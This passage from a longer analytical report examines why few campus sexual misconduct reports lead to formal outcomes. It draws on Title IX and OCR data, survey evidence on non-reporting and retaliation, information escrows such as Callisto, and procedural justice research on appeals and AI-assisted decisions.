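Case files from single universities give more detail than state totals. *Examining Sexual Misconduct Incidents Reported to Title IX Coordinators* (Branscum, Richards and Behre, 2023) covers 664 incidents reported to a large university in the western United States between 2017 and 2020. Almost 85% of the reports came from someone other than the complainant, and nearly half of all reports came from employees with a duty to report. The university resolved more than 90% of the incidents informally, often by telling the complainant where to get help. Reports from complainants were more likely than others to go through the formal process.

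*Sexual Violence and Title IX* (Coates, 2023), a doctoral dissertation, examined 151 reports of sexual violence at a large public university from 2018 to 2020. Mandated reporters had referred 87% of the complainants. After the Title IX office contacted them, 62% of complainants engaged with its staff, so more than a third of the reports went no further.

Almost all of these records predate the 2020 rule, which took effect that August. Compulsory cross-examination therefore cannot explain why three quarters of incidents in New York and the Mid-Atlantic state never went through a formal process, though it may have made matters worse since. Shiwali Patel, a lawyer at the National Women's Law Center, tells Sweeney that colleges now conduct fewer investigations, as the department predicted when it estimated the rule's cost.

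New York could be a good test of Patel's claim. Its colleges still file their returns every year, as Syracuse University's *Enough is Enough Data* explains, and state law requires them to use the preponderance standard whatever the federal rule allows. Comparing the years before and after 2020 would show whether the share of formal cases fell while the standard of proof stayed the same. The comparison would have to allow for the pandemic, which emptied campuses at about the time the rule took effect.

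Massachusetts has also begun collecting similar data, and its Department of Higher Education has reported on 2023 and 2024. Other recent figures come from individual universities and mostly concern the number of reports. At Stanford, reports rose from 175 to 222 in 2023–24, according to The Stanford Daily's *Annual reports of sexual misconduct increase by 26.9%, according to SHARE report* (2025). These figures don't show whether misconduct became more common or students became more willing to report it. At George Washington University, new reports barely changed, from 405 to 408, but the office reopened 51% more complaints after complainants asked for further support, The GW Hatchet reported. Some complainants therefore still use the channel after their files have been closed.

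### Complaining about the college

A student who believes her college mishandled a complaint can take the matter to the Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights (OCR). Filing is free, and accused students can file too. OCR decides whether the college broke civil rights law; it does not retry the original accusation. If it finds a violation, it negotiates changes with the college. If negotiations fail, OCR can move to cut off federal funding or refer the case to the Department of Justice.

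The Associated Press' *Ed. Dept. Opens Fewer Sexual Violence Investigations as Trump Dismantles It* (2026) describes two cases from 2024 that show what OCR can do. In Pennsylvania, a disabled girl told school staff that a bus driver had touched her sexually, and the school put her back on his bus that same afternoon. OCR required the district to appoint a Title IX coordinator, review earlier complaints and consider compensating the family. In the other case, OCR sided with a student whom the University of Notre Dame had expelled for sexual misconduct. He said the university never told him exactly what he was accused of and refused to interview his witnesses.

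Few complaints get this far. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published figures for 11 March to 23 September 2025 in its January 2026 report, *Department of Education Office for Civil Rights*. In that period, the Office for Civil Rights (OCR) received 9,269 complaints and opened 635 investigations, about seven for every hundred complaints. It resolved 7,072 complaints, 6,353 (90%) of them by dismissal. The other 719 ended in agreements, settlements, technical assistance or a conclusion that there was too little evidence, so not all of them brought the complainant a remedy.

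The figures cover every kind of civil rights complaint, including disability and race, at schools as well as colleges, so they do not give a rate for campus sexual misconduct. They also do not follow one group of complaints from start to finish, because some of the complaints OCR resolved had arrived before March.

OCR's manual lists more than 15 grounds for dismissal, including that the complainant has withdrawn, that the problem has already been solved, or that another agency has taken the case. An earlier GAO report on school bullying found that OCR dismissed 49% of the complaints it resolved in 2010–11 and 81% in 2019–20. The mix of complaints may have been different in 2025, but the comparison suggests that most of the rise in the dismissal rate came before the current administration.

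OCR's capacity has shrunk since then. In March 2025 the department gave layoff notices to 299 of its roughly 575 staff and closed seven of its 12 regional offices. Those staff went on paid leave while the courts considered the layoffs, and their leave had cost between $28.5 million and $38 million by mid-December. The department withdrew the notices in January 2026.

*Justice Denied* (2026), a report by Democratic staff on the Senate's education committee, counts resolution agreements, binding contracts with the Office for Civil Rights that commit a school or college to specific changes. The total fell from 507 in 2024 to 112 in 2025, and the staff blame the administration. None of the 2025 agreements concerned sexual harassment or sexual violence, although 777 sexual harassment cases and 334 sexual violence cases were pending that January. The Associated Press also found no agreements on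 sexual violence after Trump returned to office, compared with 23 in 2024 and 58 in 2018, during his first term.

The staff report is partisan and sometimes claims more than its evidence supports. For example, it says GAO found that OCR had dismissed about 90% of complaints "without review", but GAO reported only that about 90% of resolutions were dismissals. The longer record is also more mixed than the report's language suggests. OCR reached 31 Title IX agreements of all kinds in 2025, down from 80 the year before, but it had reached only 34 in 2021, under Biden, and its highest total since 2014 was 181, in 2018, under Trump. These earlier totals do less to explain the complete absence of agreements on sexual violence.

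The Associated Press reports that many firms handling Title IX cases no longer file complaints with OCR. One stopped in 2021, well before the layoffs, and now sues colleges directly. Lawyers for accused students also see little improvement. Students who cannot afford to sue have almost no other recourse.

### Why so few reports lead to discipline

Some colleges have failed to act. Richards and colleagues cite a 2014 report for Senator Claire McCaskill, which found that more than 40% of colleges had conducted no investigations in five years. Some of these colleges may have received very few reports, but a lack of complaints does not easily explain why 9% of colleges had conducted fewer investigations than the number of sexual offences they had reported to the Department of Education.

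Colleges seem to do better in the New York figures, where they processed 88% of the cases in which someone sought discipline. Richards and colleagues take this as some evidence that colleges were following victims' wishes. The evidence is fairly weak because a student whom an official talks out of complaining never appears among the 870. In these figures, a college that discourages complaints looks the same as one that respects a student's wish not to complain.

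Many complainants probably did want support without discipline. In New York, 934 people sought a no-contact order, slightly more than the 870 cases in which someone sought the conduct process. State law requires colleges to seek the victim's consent before they investigate. The channel worked for a student who wanted to change rooms and did so within a week, even though the records show no finding or sanction. Others may have settled for support because they feared retaliation or a long investigation.

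Third-party reports make the numbers harder to interpret. When a lecturer passes on something a student mentioned in an essay, the office records an incident, but the student may never have wanted to complain. If complainants made only 15% of the reports in New York, as at the university Branscum and colleagues studied, they would have made about 570, well below the 870 cases in which someone sought the conduct process. Third-party reporting could then account for the entire drop at the first stage. New York's data can't confirm this because they do not record who made each report.

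Some reports contain too little to act on. Most of the accused people in the university study were unknown or anonymous, and a college can't hold a hearing against someone it can't identify. In New York, 40% of findings were "not responsible", which Richards and colleagues see as a sign that colleges were not pursuing only the easy cases. It could also reflect thin evidence, poor investigation or false accusations, and the records don't show which.

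How colleges treat such evidence matters greatly to accused students, since an expulsion can end their education and damage their careers. Law professors at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania signed open letters in 2014 and 2015 protesting that their universities' procedures lacked due process, the basic protections owed to anyone facing punishment. More than 500 accused students sued their colleges between 2011 and 2019 for denying them a fair process. *Crucial due process rights restored for America's college students*, by the civil liberties group FIRE, argues that the 2024 rule made unreliable decisions more likely by removing safeguards.

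This objection is right that a good channel should protect the accused. A college that expelled everyone named in a complaint would lose no complaints, but it would punish innocent people. Notice of the charge, access to the evidence and a right of appeal also protect complainants, because a decision made without them is easier to overturn. But due process does not explain most of the losses in these records, because it applies mainly after a formal complaint, and 77% of New York's incidents never got that far. Fear of cross-examination could deter students from complaining, though cross-examination was not yet compulsory nationwide when New York collected the 2018 figures.

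The large early loss most likely results from third-party reports and complainants who wanted only support, along with some discouragement by colleges. No available dataset shows how much each contributed. If most early losses are third-party reports that the complainant never wanted, simplifying the complaint form will do little to raise the number of formal cases.

State totals can't settle the question because they don't follow individual cases. New York's form puts withdrawn complaints and informal resolutions in one category, so a student who gave up is counted the same way as one who reached an agreement she was happy with. The totals also count referrals to services, but not whether anyone received help or benefited from it. Coates looked at one possible benefit, staying at university, and found no significant link between it and engaging with the Title IX office. However, only 25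 of the 151 complainants dropped out, so the study could easily have missed a link.

Complaint data omit people who never report. In Sweeney's article, Vitchers says that fewer than 10% of student survivors report to their college, the police or another official body. If 10% reported to their college, and 10.8% of those reports led to a finding of "responsible", as in New York, about one survivor in a hundred would obtain such a finding. This is a rough illustration because it assumes that every report is true and made by the survivor. Richards and colleagues recommend asking complainants, respondents and coordinators directly how they made their decisions.

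## Why people do not report, and why they drop out

To learn why most victims never report, researchers have to ask them. A simple decision rule helps to organise the answers. A person reports when

p × V > C + q × R

Here p is the chance that reporting will bring help, V is what that help is worth to her, C is the effort and exposure that reporting involves, q is the chance of retaliation (any penalty, open or subtle, for reporting), and R is the harm retaliation would do to her.

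As an invented example, suppose a student thinks reporting has a 30% chance of getting her help that she values at 100. She rates the effort of reporting at 15, and she sees a 20% chance of retaliation, which she rates at 50. The expected benefit is 30 and the expected burden is 25, so she reports. If a long delay cuts the value of the help to 80, the expected benefit falls to 24 and she stays silent. Even without the delay, she stays silent if she thinks the chance of retaliation is 35%, because the expected burden rises to 32.5.

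These are all her own estimates, and they may be wrong. She decides again at each later stage whether to continue. The effort she has already made no longer counts against continuing, which makes her more likely to carry on, but by then she has also seen how the staff treat her. If they lose her evidence, she will think she is less likely to get help and may withdraw.

### What students told a 2024 survey

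*Report on the 2024 Higher Education Sexual Misconduct and Awareness Survey* (Cantor, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) surveyed students at ten universities, including Harvard, Stanford and Iowa State, about sexual misconduct and what they did afterwards. Of the 180,323 students invited, 42,133 (23.4%) completed the survey. The universities were not a random sample, so the results do not describe US students in general.

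Women contacted a programme, such as a counselling service, the Title IX office or the police, after 30.2% of incidents in which someone penetrated them by force or when they could not consent, and men did so after 15.4%. The report's summary applies these figures to all sexual contact under those conditions, but the main text shows that students contacted a programme only about half as often after sexual touching.

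Contacting a programme also doesn't necessarily mean making a complaint. Including victims of harassment, stalking and partner violence, 15.9% of victims contacted any programme, and 31.1% of those, or about 5% of all victims, contacted the Title IX office.

The table shows why women did not contact a programme after incidents involving penetration.

| Reason | Gave this reason | Called it the most important | Place in the rule |
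|---|---|---|---|
| Could handle it herself | 52.3% | 21.5% | Low value of help |
| Not serious enough | 47.2% | 17.7% | Low value, or high effort |
| Embarrassed, ashamed, or too hard emotionally | 37.8% | 15.0% | High exposure |
| Did not think the programme could help | 24.6% | 8.1% | Low chance of help |
| Did not want to get the person into trouble | 24.4% | 5.7% | Low value of punishment |

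The two most common reasons concern how much the help is worth, but they may hide other reasons. A student who expects officials to disbelieve her, for example, might decide to handle it herself. Cantor and colleagues point out that "not serious enough" could mean the incident broke no rule, or that reporting seemed worse than the incident. They asked women who had chosen this reason or "other" for more detail. About 69% said they were not injured, 56% that alcohol was involved, and 44% that such events seem common. Yet women described at least one emotional or behavioural effect, such as fear or trouble sleeping, after 93% of incidents involving penetration.

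Victims trust officials much less than students overall do. Of all students, 57.6% thought officials were very or extremely likely to take a report seriously, compared with 37.4% of students who had experienced sexual contact by force or when unable to consent. The shares who thought a fair investigation was that likely were 44.6% and 25.1%. Few victims contact the Title IX office, so most of them cannot have learned this distrust from their own complaints. Part of the gap probably reflects gender, because women are more often victims than men and also trust officials less. Among undergraduates, 45.4% of women expected officials to take a report seriously, compared with 67.6% of men.

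About 80% of students had taken training on sexual misconduct, but only 14.5% felt very or extremely knowledgeable about what happens after a report.

Students who contacted a programme found 41% of those contacts of little or no use and 33.3% very or extremely useful. They felt pressure not to file a complaint in 7.9% of contacts and pressure to file one in 8.6%. Open discouragement therefore seems to explain only a small part of the early losses in college records, although an official can discourage a student without her feeling pressured.

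### Where the rule fails

The rule describes someone who knows she has been harmed and can weigh her options. Women said they felt numb or detached after 64% of the incidents involving penetration. A person in that state may not weigh her options for weeks, and by then messages and physical evidence may be gone.

Others are unsure what happened. In 22% of the incidents in which a woman had taken or been given alcohol or another drug, she was unsure whether she had been unconscious or asleep. Of the women who gave more detail about their answer of "not serious enough" or "other", about 52% said the event had begun consensually. A promise of a fair investigation does little for someone who has not yet decided that there is anything to investigate. Concrete examples of what the rules forbid may help her more.

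Shame could go into the rule as a harm of exposure. But while a college can shorten a form or protect a student's name, the student may feel ashamed even if nobody else ever finds out. Still, 88% of women told someone about incidents involving penetration, most often a friend. Giving friends good information could therefore help a channel reach many victims who do not report.

### Retaliation and counter-complaints

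*The Cost of Reporting* (Nesbitt and Carson, 2021) describes a survey by Know Your IX, a survivor-led campaign group, of 107 people who had reported sexual violence to their schools or colleges. Of these, 23% said the accused person or that person's lawyer had threatened to sue them for defamation. About 10% had faced another form of retaliation, the counter-complaint, in which the accused person files a complaint against the complainant. Schools had punished or threatened to punish 15% for conduct connected with the incident, such as drinking. In all, 39% took a leave of absence, changed schools or dropped out.

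These percentages do not measure how likely an ordinary complainant is to face retaliation. Know Your IX recruited respondents through its social media accounts and through email lists of advocates and Title IX lawyers, which favour people whose cases went badly. It did not check what they said with the schools or the accused. Some counter-complaints may be true, and a defamation suit is a legitimate remedy for someone falsely accused. Nesbitt and Carson also argue that counter-complaints are increasing, citing the fact that 80% of the people who faced them had reported in 2018 or later. But only about ten people faced counter-complaints, and roughly half of all respondents had reported in those years, so the pattern could be chance.

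The survey is more useful for showing how retaliation works. One art student said the man she accused searched her social media for her artwork and reported it to the university as harassment at least ten times. None of the artwork named him, but she had to answer each complaint. Another woman's university found a classmate responsible for raping her and suspended him. Six months later, he accused her of raping him on the night of the assault, although he had earlier called the encounter consensual. The university dismissed his complaint. When she started an online petition for better support for survivors, he filed another complaint that listed "change.org" as the location of the incident.

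A college cannot refuse all counter-complaints, but it can check quickly whether a new one reopens a question it has already decided. It can also promise not to punish complainants for drinking. Both steps would help even if retaliation is rare, because a large enough penalty deters people even when it is unlikely. In the example above, a 5% chance of a lawsuit that would cost her 1,000 adds 50 to the right side of the rule, and the left side is only 30. Employees deciding whether to report their own company make a similar calculation about their jobs.

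### Delay and exhaustion

Delay makes help less useful, since a student who has already dropped the class she shared with her attacker gains little from a new timetable. It can also make a complaint less likely to succeed, because witnesses forget or graduate.

Baylor University in Texas dismissed its football coach in 2016 after an outside review criticised its handling of sexual assault reports. The federal Office for Civil Rights then examined the university's record from 2014 to 2020. Good Morning America's *Federal report on Baylor finds delays in Title IX cases* describes a 2017 case involving football players, in which the Office found that Baylor took 351 days to resolve the complaints against three students and 447 days for a fourth. Baylor expelled three players, so the case would count as a success in most records, but 447 days is nearly a third of a four-year degree. Delay also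 hurts accused students, and Baylor had suspended some accused athletes before reaching a finding.

Between January 2017 and September 2020, Baylor received 1,578 complaints of sexual harassment. It fully investigated 6% and closed 34% because the complainant declined the process. The Office for Civil Rights questioned whether Baylor tracked why people declined, so the number who gave up because of delays is unknown. Baylor replied that it had long since fixed nearly all the problems.

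Some delays occur because one institution waits for another to finish its work. One respondent to the Know Your IX survey spent 519 days on the same campus as the man she had accused, because her university postponed the hearing until the criminal case closed. Another respondent reported in her first semester and still had no result in her final year.

Small obstacles make complaining harder at every stage. One woman called a Title IX office to ask how to file a report, and nobody called back. Others said that coordinators had lost evidence or forgotten to include it. When a complainant asked to move a hearing so that her main witness could attend, officials refused because they had already ordered the catering. Sara Ahmed's *Complaint!* (2021), which draws on interviews with people who complained within universities, argues that exhaustion can stop a complaint without anyone formally rejecting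 it. This can happen whether or not an official intends it, and the file will show only that the complainant withdrew.

### Losing control of the report

Where most staff are mandated reporters, a student who confides in a lecturer can start an official process without meaning to. Researchers call this policy compelled disclosure. Under the alternative, consented disclosure, the employee explains the options and reports only if the student agrees.

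Freyd's online reading list, *Scholarly and Scientific Research Relevant to Required Reporting*, summarises a 2018 article she wrote with Kathryn Holland and Lilia Cortina on mandatory reporting of college sexual assault. They examined the policies of 150 universities and found that the great majority required most or all employees to report. They also found little evidence that this increases reports or helps survivors, and some signs of harm. Their reply to a comment by the psychologist Amie Newins, *Advocating alternatives to mandatory reporting of college sexual assault* (2019), welcomes her practical advice for psychologists who have to work under such policies, but repeats that evidence for the policies' safety and effectiveness is limited.

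The best argument for compelled disclosure is that a report can protect other people. The decision rule counts only what help is worth to the complainant, but the offender's next victim would also benefit. Students who weigh only their own interests will therefore report less often than would be best for everyone.

Students may respond to compelled disclosure by telling nobody. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 students would confide in staff under a consent policy and 40 of them would agree to a report. If compelled disclosure turns every conversation into a report but only 50 students now confide in staff, reports rise from 40 to 50 and the policy looks successful. But the other 50 students have lost the support they would have had from talking to someone, and some of the 50 reports concern people who will refuse to take part.

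Nobody has measured these numbers well. *A mixed method examination of support for two college sexual assault … policy approaches* (Holland, Howard Valdivia and Driessen, 2025) reviews several studies in which students said they would be less likely to come forward under compelled disclosure. These studies mostly asked about imagined situations, and people do not always act as they predict.

Their own survey asked 640 students and 403 other adults which policy they preferred. About 68% of the students chose consented disclosure, including 73% of those who had experienced sexual assault. The other adults split almost evenly, and an earlier study by Budd and Frye (2023) found that most adults preferred compelled disclosure. People with less trust in universities' responses were slightly more likely to want consent. Supporters of compelled disclosure mostly wrote about punishing offenders and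 protecting other students, while supporters of consent wrote about the survivor's choice and wellbeing. Because the two groups have partly different concerns, better evidence on reporting rates would not settle the whole disagreement.

Even a student who accepts a compelled disclosure policy needs to know about it before she speaks. *University Website Communication about Sexual Assault in the Context of Compelled Disclosure* (2022) found that universities' websites often leave out the policy or describe confidentiality in confusing or inaccurate ways. One student who helped with the study asked about a university's site, "How is a student to know who they can talk to?"

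Whom a student tells about a sexual assault may affect how supported she feels. Kayla Sall's thesis *Institutional Betrayal: Students' Experiences with Formally Reporting a College Sexual Assault* surveyed 28 women at East Carolina University. Those who told a confidential source described more support and less betrayal than those who went to the Title IX office or campus police. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small, and women who chose a formal route may have wanted things that are harder to deliver. The 2024 federal rule would have required nearly every college to adopt compelled disclosure, but the 2020 rule now in force lets each college decide.

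### Watching what happens to others

People also learn about a channel by seeing how it treats others who complain. *Secondary Institutional Betrayal* (PettyJohn, Kynn and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 12 young women who had survived sexual assault. The title refers to the mistrust that survivors feel after seeing, mostly in the news, how institutions treat other survivors. Many of the women said that what they had seen would probably deter them from reporting a future assault.

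Twelve interviews cannot show how common this is, and the women were predicting their own behaviour. Still, the idea helps explain why so many victims in the 2024 survey distrusted officials they had never approached. A high school student in the Know Your IX survey gave a more direct example. She wrote that the boy who assaulted her had also assaulted other girls, who decided not to come forward after seeing how the school treated her.

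One badly handled complaint can deter several later ones. The organisation then receives fewer complaints and may conclude that its problem is shrinking.

### Information escrows

Sometimes several victims would each report if they knew that another would too. An information escrow holds their reports until a set condition is met, usually that a second person names the same offender. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes using one for reports of sexual harassment at universities.

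They argue that the first person to complain is at a disadvantage for two reasons. It is her word against the offender's, so he can attack her credibility more easily. She may also be unsure whether what he did, such as a long hug, counts as harassment, and another student's complaint would help her decide. In their design, a victim writes her account and leaves it with a trusted third party, who sends it to the authorities only when somebody else names the same person, and then sends both accounts together. Until then her account stays sealed, though she can still complain directly.

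The sealed accounts can also be stronger evidence. Neither person knows that the other exists, so neither can copy the other's story, and each account dates from soon after the event.

Ayres and Unkovic built a simple model to see whether an escrow would lead to more investigations. Take a professor who harasses two students, each with a 10% chance of complaining directly. Without an escrow, the chance that at least one complains is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Now suppose that the escrow attracts 5% of the victims who would have complained directly and 15% of those who would have stayed silent. Each student then has a 9.5% chance of complaining directly and a 14% chance of using the escrow. An investigation starts if either complains directly or both use the escrow:

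(1 − 0.905²) + 0.14² = 20.1%

| Students harassed by the professor | Chance of investigation without escrow | With escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 20.1% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% |
| Average for harassing professors | 27.3% | 31.2% |

The gain is modest and depends on assumptions that Ayres and Unkovic drew from informal conversations with professors and students. Offenders with a single victim become slightly safer, because the victim may leave her complaint in the escrow, where no other complaint can match it. About 74% of escrowed complaints never match another. If 70% of victims would have complained directly without the escrow, it lowers the average chance of an investigation from 94.6% to 93.8%.

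An escrow therefore works best where each wrongdoer has many victims but few complain, as with many AI harms. An escrow that matched complaints by employer might have revealed the pattern in iTutorGroup's rejections, but only if some applicants had first suspected that something was wrong.

The accused has reasons to object to an escrow. A complaint may emerge years later, when he no longer remembers where he was or who could support his account, while the accuser has a detailed record made at the time. Two people could also agree to enter false complaints, although investigators can check whether they know each other. Escrows can fail for lack of matches, too. Courts in Nebraska once ran one for settlement offers in lawsuits, and only one of 252 offers led to a settlement.

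The non-profit organisation Callisto runs a version for US colleges. Callisto's *Connecting survivors* describes how a user enters an identifier for the offender, such as a phone number, email address or social media account, and the system looks for the same entry from someone else. These identifiers make false matches less likely than names, which can be misspelt or shared. After a match, Callisto offers each person free, confidential advice on their legal options and lets them decide whether to report, whereas Ayres and Unkovic would forward matched complaints automatically.

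Callisto says that 15% of entries in a two-year pilot found a match, including some between people at different colleges. *Our Impact* says that the system opened to every US college in autumn 2023 and that people in 49 states have created accounts. The match rate shows that the system can connect victims who would probably never have found each other. These are Callisto's own figures, and they do not show how many matches led to reports, investigations or remedies.

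The US military runs a similar programme called CATCH, in which the government holds the entries itself. According to the Department of Defense's *CATCH Fact Sheet SVC VLC*, specially assigned investigators compare each entry with the others and with law enforcement databases. They work at a central headquarters, away from the victim's base, which should reduce the risk that someone in her unit learns of the entry.

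Even a match with another report will not persuade everyone to proceed. In February 2019 a woman told Baylor that an athlete had sexually assaulted her, but she was reluctant to go further because she believed the university would favour him. Seven months later, officials told her that someone else had reported the same athlete for sexual assault, but she still declined to proceed.

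## What makes people accept a procedure as fair

The woman at Baylor who declined to proceed judged the procedure before it began. Psychologists use "procedural justice" to mean how fair people think the process behind a decision was, and they separate it from distributive justice, the fairness of the decision itself. Their best-known claim is that people will often accept a decision against them if they think the procedure was fair. Every redress channel has to turn down some complaints, so it matters whether the claim is true.

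### Control, rules and respect

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker founded the field with *Procedural Justice* (1975), a book of experiments on how people want to settle disputes. They distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, meaning control over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears. In a US civil trial, lawyers for the two sides choose and question the witnesses, and a judge or jury decides. In a German civil trial, the judge also directs the gathering of evidence.

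*Procedure* (1976), by LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, describes an experiment they had published with Thibaut and Walker two years earlier. Some participants were in a dispute where the available evidence favoured them, and others were in one where it counted against them. A third group did not know which position they would be in, an idea borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls. The researchers then compared the groups' preferences among five procedures.

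All three groups most preferred the adversary procedure, in which each side presents its own case and a neutral third party decides, and liked bargaining least. Participants with the evidence on their side were keener than their opponents to let the decision-maker control the evidence. Those who did not know their position preferred procedures they thought would help the weaker side while giving both sides a hearing.

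So people seem to want to put their own case but let somebody neutral decide. *How litigants evaluate the characteristics of legal procedures* describes a survey of 413 people with civil cases in California, Oregon and Utah, who wanted something similar. They preferred a third party to be in control, especially if a lawyer spoke for them. They least liked procedures in which they talked freely with the other side, which is what a redress channel offers when it sends a complainant back to negotiate with the company that harmed her.

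The best procedure may depend on the dispute. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, reports three experiments in which people thought that "whodunit" cases were mainly about finding the truth, and that cases about whether someone behaved reasonably were mainly about justice. They were more willing to accept a tribunal's authority when its procedure suited the dispute, for example, when the decision-maker led the investigation into a question of fact. Angela Lipps's case was a whodunit, so a neutral investigator who promptly checked her bank records might have seemed fair to her even if she had little control over the evidence.

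In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules that people use to judge whether a procedure is fair. It should be consistent across people and over time, free of bias, and based on accurate information. It should be correctable, so that someone can reverse a mistake, and representative, so that it considers everyone it affects. It should also be ethical, which rules out deception, for example.

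These rules can conflict. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide from an association of people who moderate online content, explains that an appeal that copies the original review is consistent but may repeat its error. An appeal that considers new context can correct the error, but if moderators and appeal reviewers keep disagreeing, they may lift and reimpose a user's penalty several times.

Thibaut and Walker thought people valued control over the process because it helped them get a fair result. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in 1988 that people also take their treatment as a sign of their standing in a group. In this account, people care about having a say (voice), being treated with respect, and having a neutral decision-maker.

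Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested the two explanations in 1990. They let some students comment on their work target before it was set, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, which fits Thibaut and Walker's explanation. But those who commented too late to change anything still thought it fairer than those who had no say did, which fits Lind and Tyler's.

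People may not need to speak to consider a procedure fair. In an experiment with 100 undergraduates, *Action or opportunity* found that having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, while speaking did not. A low number of appeals therefore doesn't show that the right to appeal is worthless to people.

### How much the outcome matters

*An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviewed research comparing procedure with outcome. Fair outcomes had more influence on people's satisfaction with the result, while fair procedures more strongly affected their opinion of the institution. Procedure mattered most to people who got bad outcomes. A redress channel that treats losing complainants well might therefore keep their respect even if they are unhappy with the result.

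Most of this research concerned courts, police and employers. Naomi Creutzfeldt, a legal scholar, extended it to ombudsmen by surveying users of 14 British, German and French schemes. The University of Westminster's *Enhancing access to justice through alternative dispute resolution* reports more than 3,000 responses. The schemes had reason to doubt the theory. Ombuds Research's *Book review* of her 2018 book notes that, according to ombudsmen's annual reports, a user's outcome determines their overall experience.

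Creutzfeldt and Bradford (2016), in *Dispute Resolution Outside of Courts*, analysed answers from 1,306 people who had used British ombudsmen for complaints about health care, councils, banks, lawyers, and energy and telecoms companies. About 51% were willing to accept the outcome and 39% were unwilling. The researchers estimated how acceptance varied with perceived fairness and with whether the person had won, holding other factors at their average.

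| Comparison | Chance of accepting, lower | Chance of accepting, higher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness one standard deviation below or above average, as published | 17% | 91% | 74 points |
| The same, recalculated from the published coefficient | 30% | 82% | 52 points |
| Unfavourable or favourable outcome | 28% | 85% | 57 points |

The table includes the second row because the published percentages do not match the rest of the paper. A person with average perceived fairness had a 58% chance of accepting. The coefficient for perceived fairness is 1.66 and the standard deviation of perceived fairness is 0.72, so one standard deviation should change the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of accepting) by about 1.2. The chance of accepting is then 30% at one standard deviation below average and 82% at one above. On these figures, procedure and outcome matter about equally, although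 a standard deviation of fairness and a win are not really comparable.

Perceived fairness is also hard to separate from winning. Whether users won accounted for about 45% of the differences in how fair they thought the procedure was. Users may have judged the procedure fair because they won, or unfair because they lost. Since everyone answered after learning their result, the survey can't show how much of the link between fairness and acceptance comes from fair treatment itself.

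Users who found the first staff they dealt with helpful, respectful and neutral tended to think the whole service was fair, even after allowing for the outcome. *How do complainants experience the ombuds procedure?* also identifies first impressions and being heard as important in Creutzfeldt's research. People were less willing to accept an outcome they did not expect. Those who wanted money cared about procedure as much as everyone else, so a company should not assume that a refund makes courtesy unnecessary.

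Only 17% of the people invited to take part responded. The respondents' average age was 59, and 65% had a degree. All of them had found an ombudsman and finished a case, so their responses provide little evidence about people who gave up.

### Appeals, explanations and human reviewers

Experiments can separate the effect of a procedure from the effect of its outcome. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on automated decisions to remove or restrict social media content. It compared several kinds of appeal with no appeal. None of the appeals made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or gave people a greater sense of control.

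The reason may be that users, in their written appeals, challenged the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system as well as the decision itself. A reviewer who can only restore a post can't answer those broader objections. In *Contestability for content moderation* (2021), people from communities that had had trouble with moderation designed their own systems, which added representation for users, better communication and more compassion.

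A more recent experiment found that people do value appeals. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The researchers varied six features of the systems independently.

| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance of choosing it |
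|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| AI screens and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 points |
| Human review after a rejection (appeal) | 15.6 points |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

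The value of an appeal hardly changed between the lowest and highest error rates. If people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should value them more in a system that makes more mistakes. The result fits Lind and Tyler's view that people value procedure partly for its own sake. Wang and colleagues accept that there are other explanations. Applicants may doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes, or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate.

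The two experiments don't necessarily contradict each other. Job seekers compared systems side by side before anyone had rejected them, and their appeals took no time or effort. Vaccaro and colleagues studied reactions to unfavourable decisions. People may well want a right to appeal and still find it little consolation after they lose.

Human involvement does not always make a decision seem fairer. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the ability to contest a decision made it seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect. Wang and colleagues discuss a similar result from an experiment on loans, and suggest that the human there only supervised the system, whereas the human in their own experiment made the decision.

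The evidence on AI reviewers is thinner. Wang and colleagues sent every appeal they offered to a human. They cite a 2022 study in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who did it. *Common sense or censorship*, an experiment with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal, found that people saw algorithmic moderators as more transparent than human ones, especially when they received no explanation. But *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* describes serious gaps in automated appeals, as experienced by activists, sex educators and others who had lost posts or accounts. The most useful test would be to give the same appeals to human and AI reviewers, which none of these studies did.

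Explanations help only if they are informative. In *Common sense or censorship*, sending users to the community guidelines for more information reduced their trust and made the content removal seem less fair. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports interviews with people who had taken part in group decisions through AI interviews, voting or both. Several did not accept a majority vote as a sufficient reason for a result, and one asked for "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass".

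Even a good explanation may not help someone win an appeal. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that people need evidence that would overturn the decision. For example, a rejected job applicant may learn that the software gave her a low score for experience. To challenge the score, she needs to know that the software misread the dates on her CV.

### Fair treatment and wrong decisions

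If people accept decisions because they were treated well, a polite organisation can leave more of its mistakes uncorrected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company wrongly rejects 100 complaints and that 60% of appeals succeed. If the staff are rude, 50 people appeal and 30 get the right result. If the staff are courteous, satisfaction may rise, but only 25 people appeal and 15 get the right result. The ombudsman survey could not detect this problem, because it asked whether users accepted decisions and had no independent measure of whether the decisions were right.

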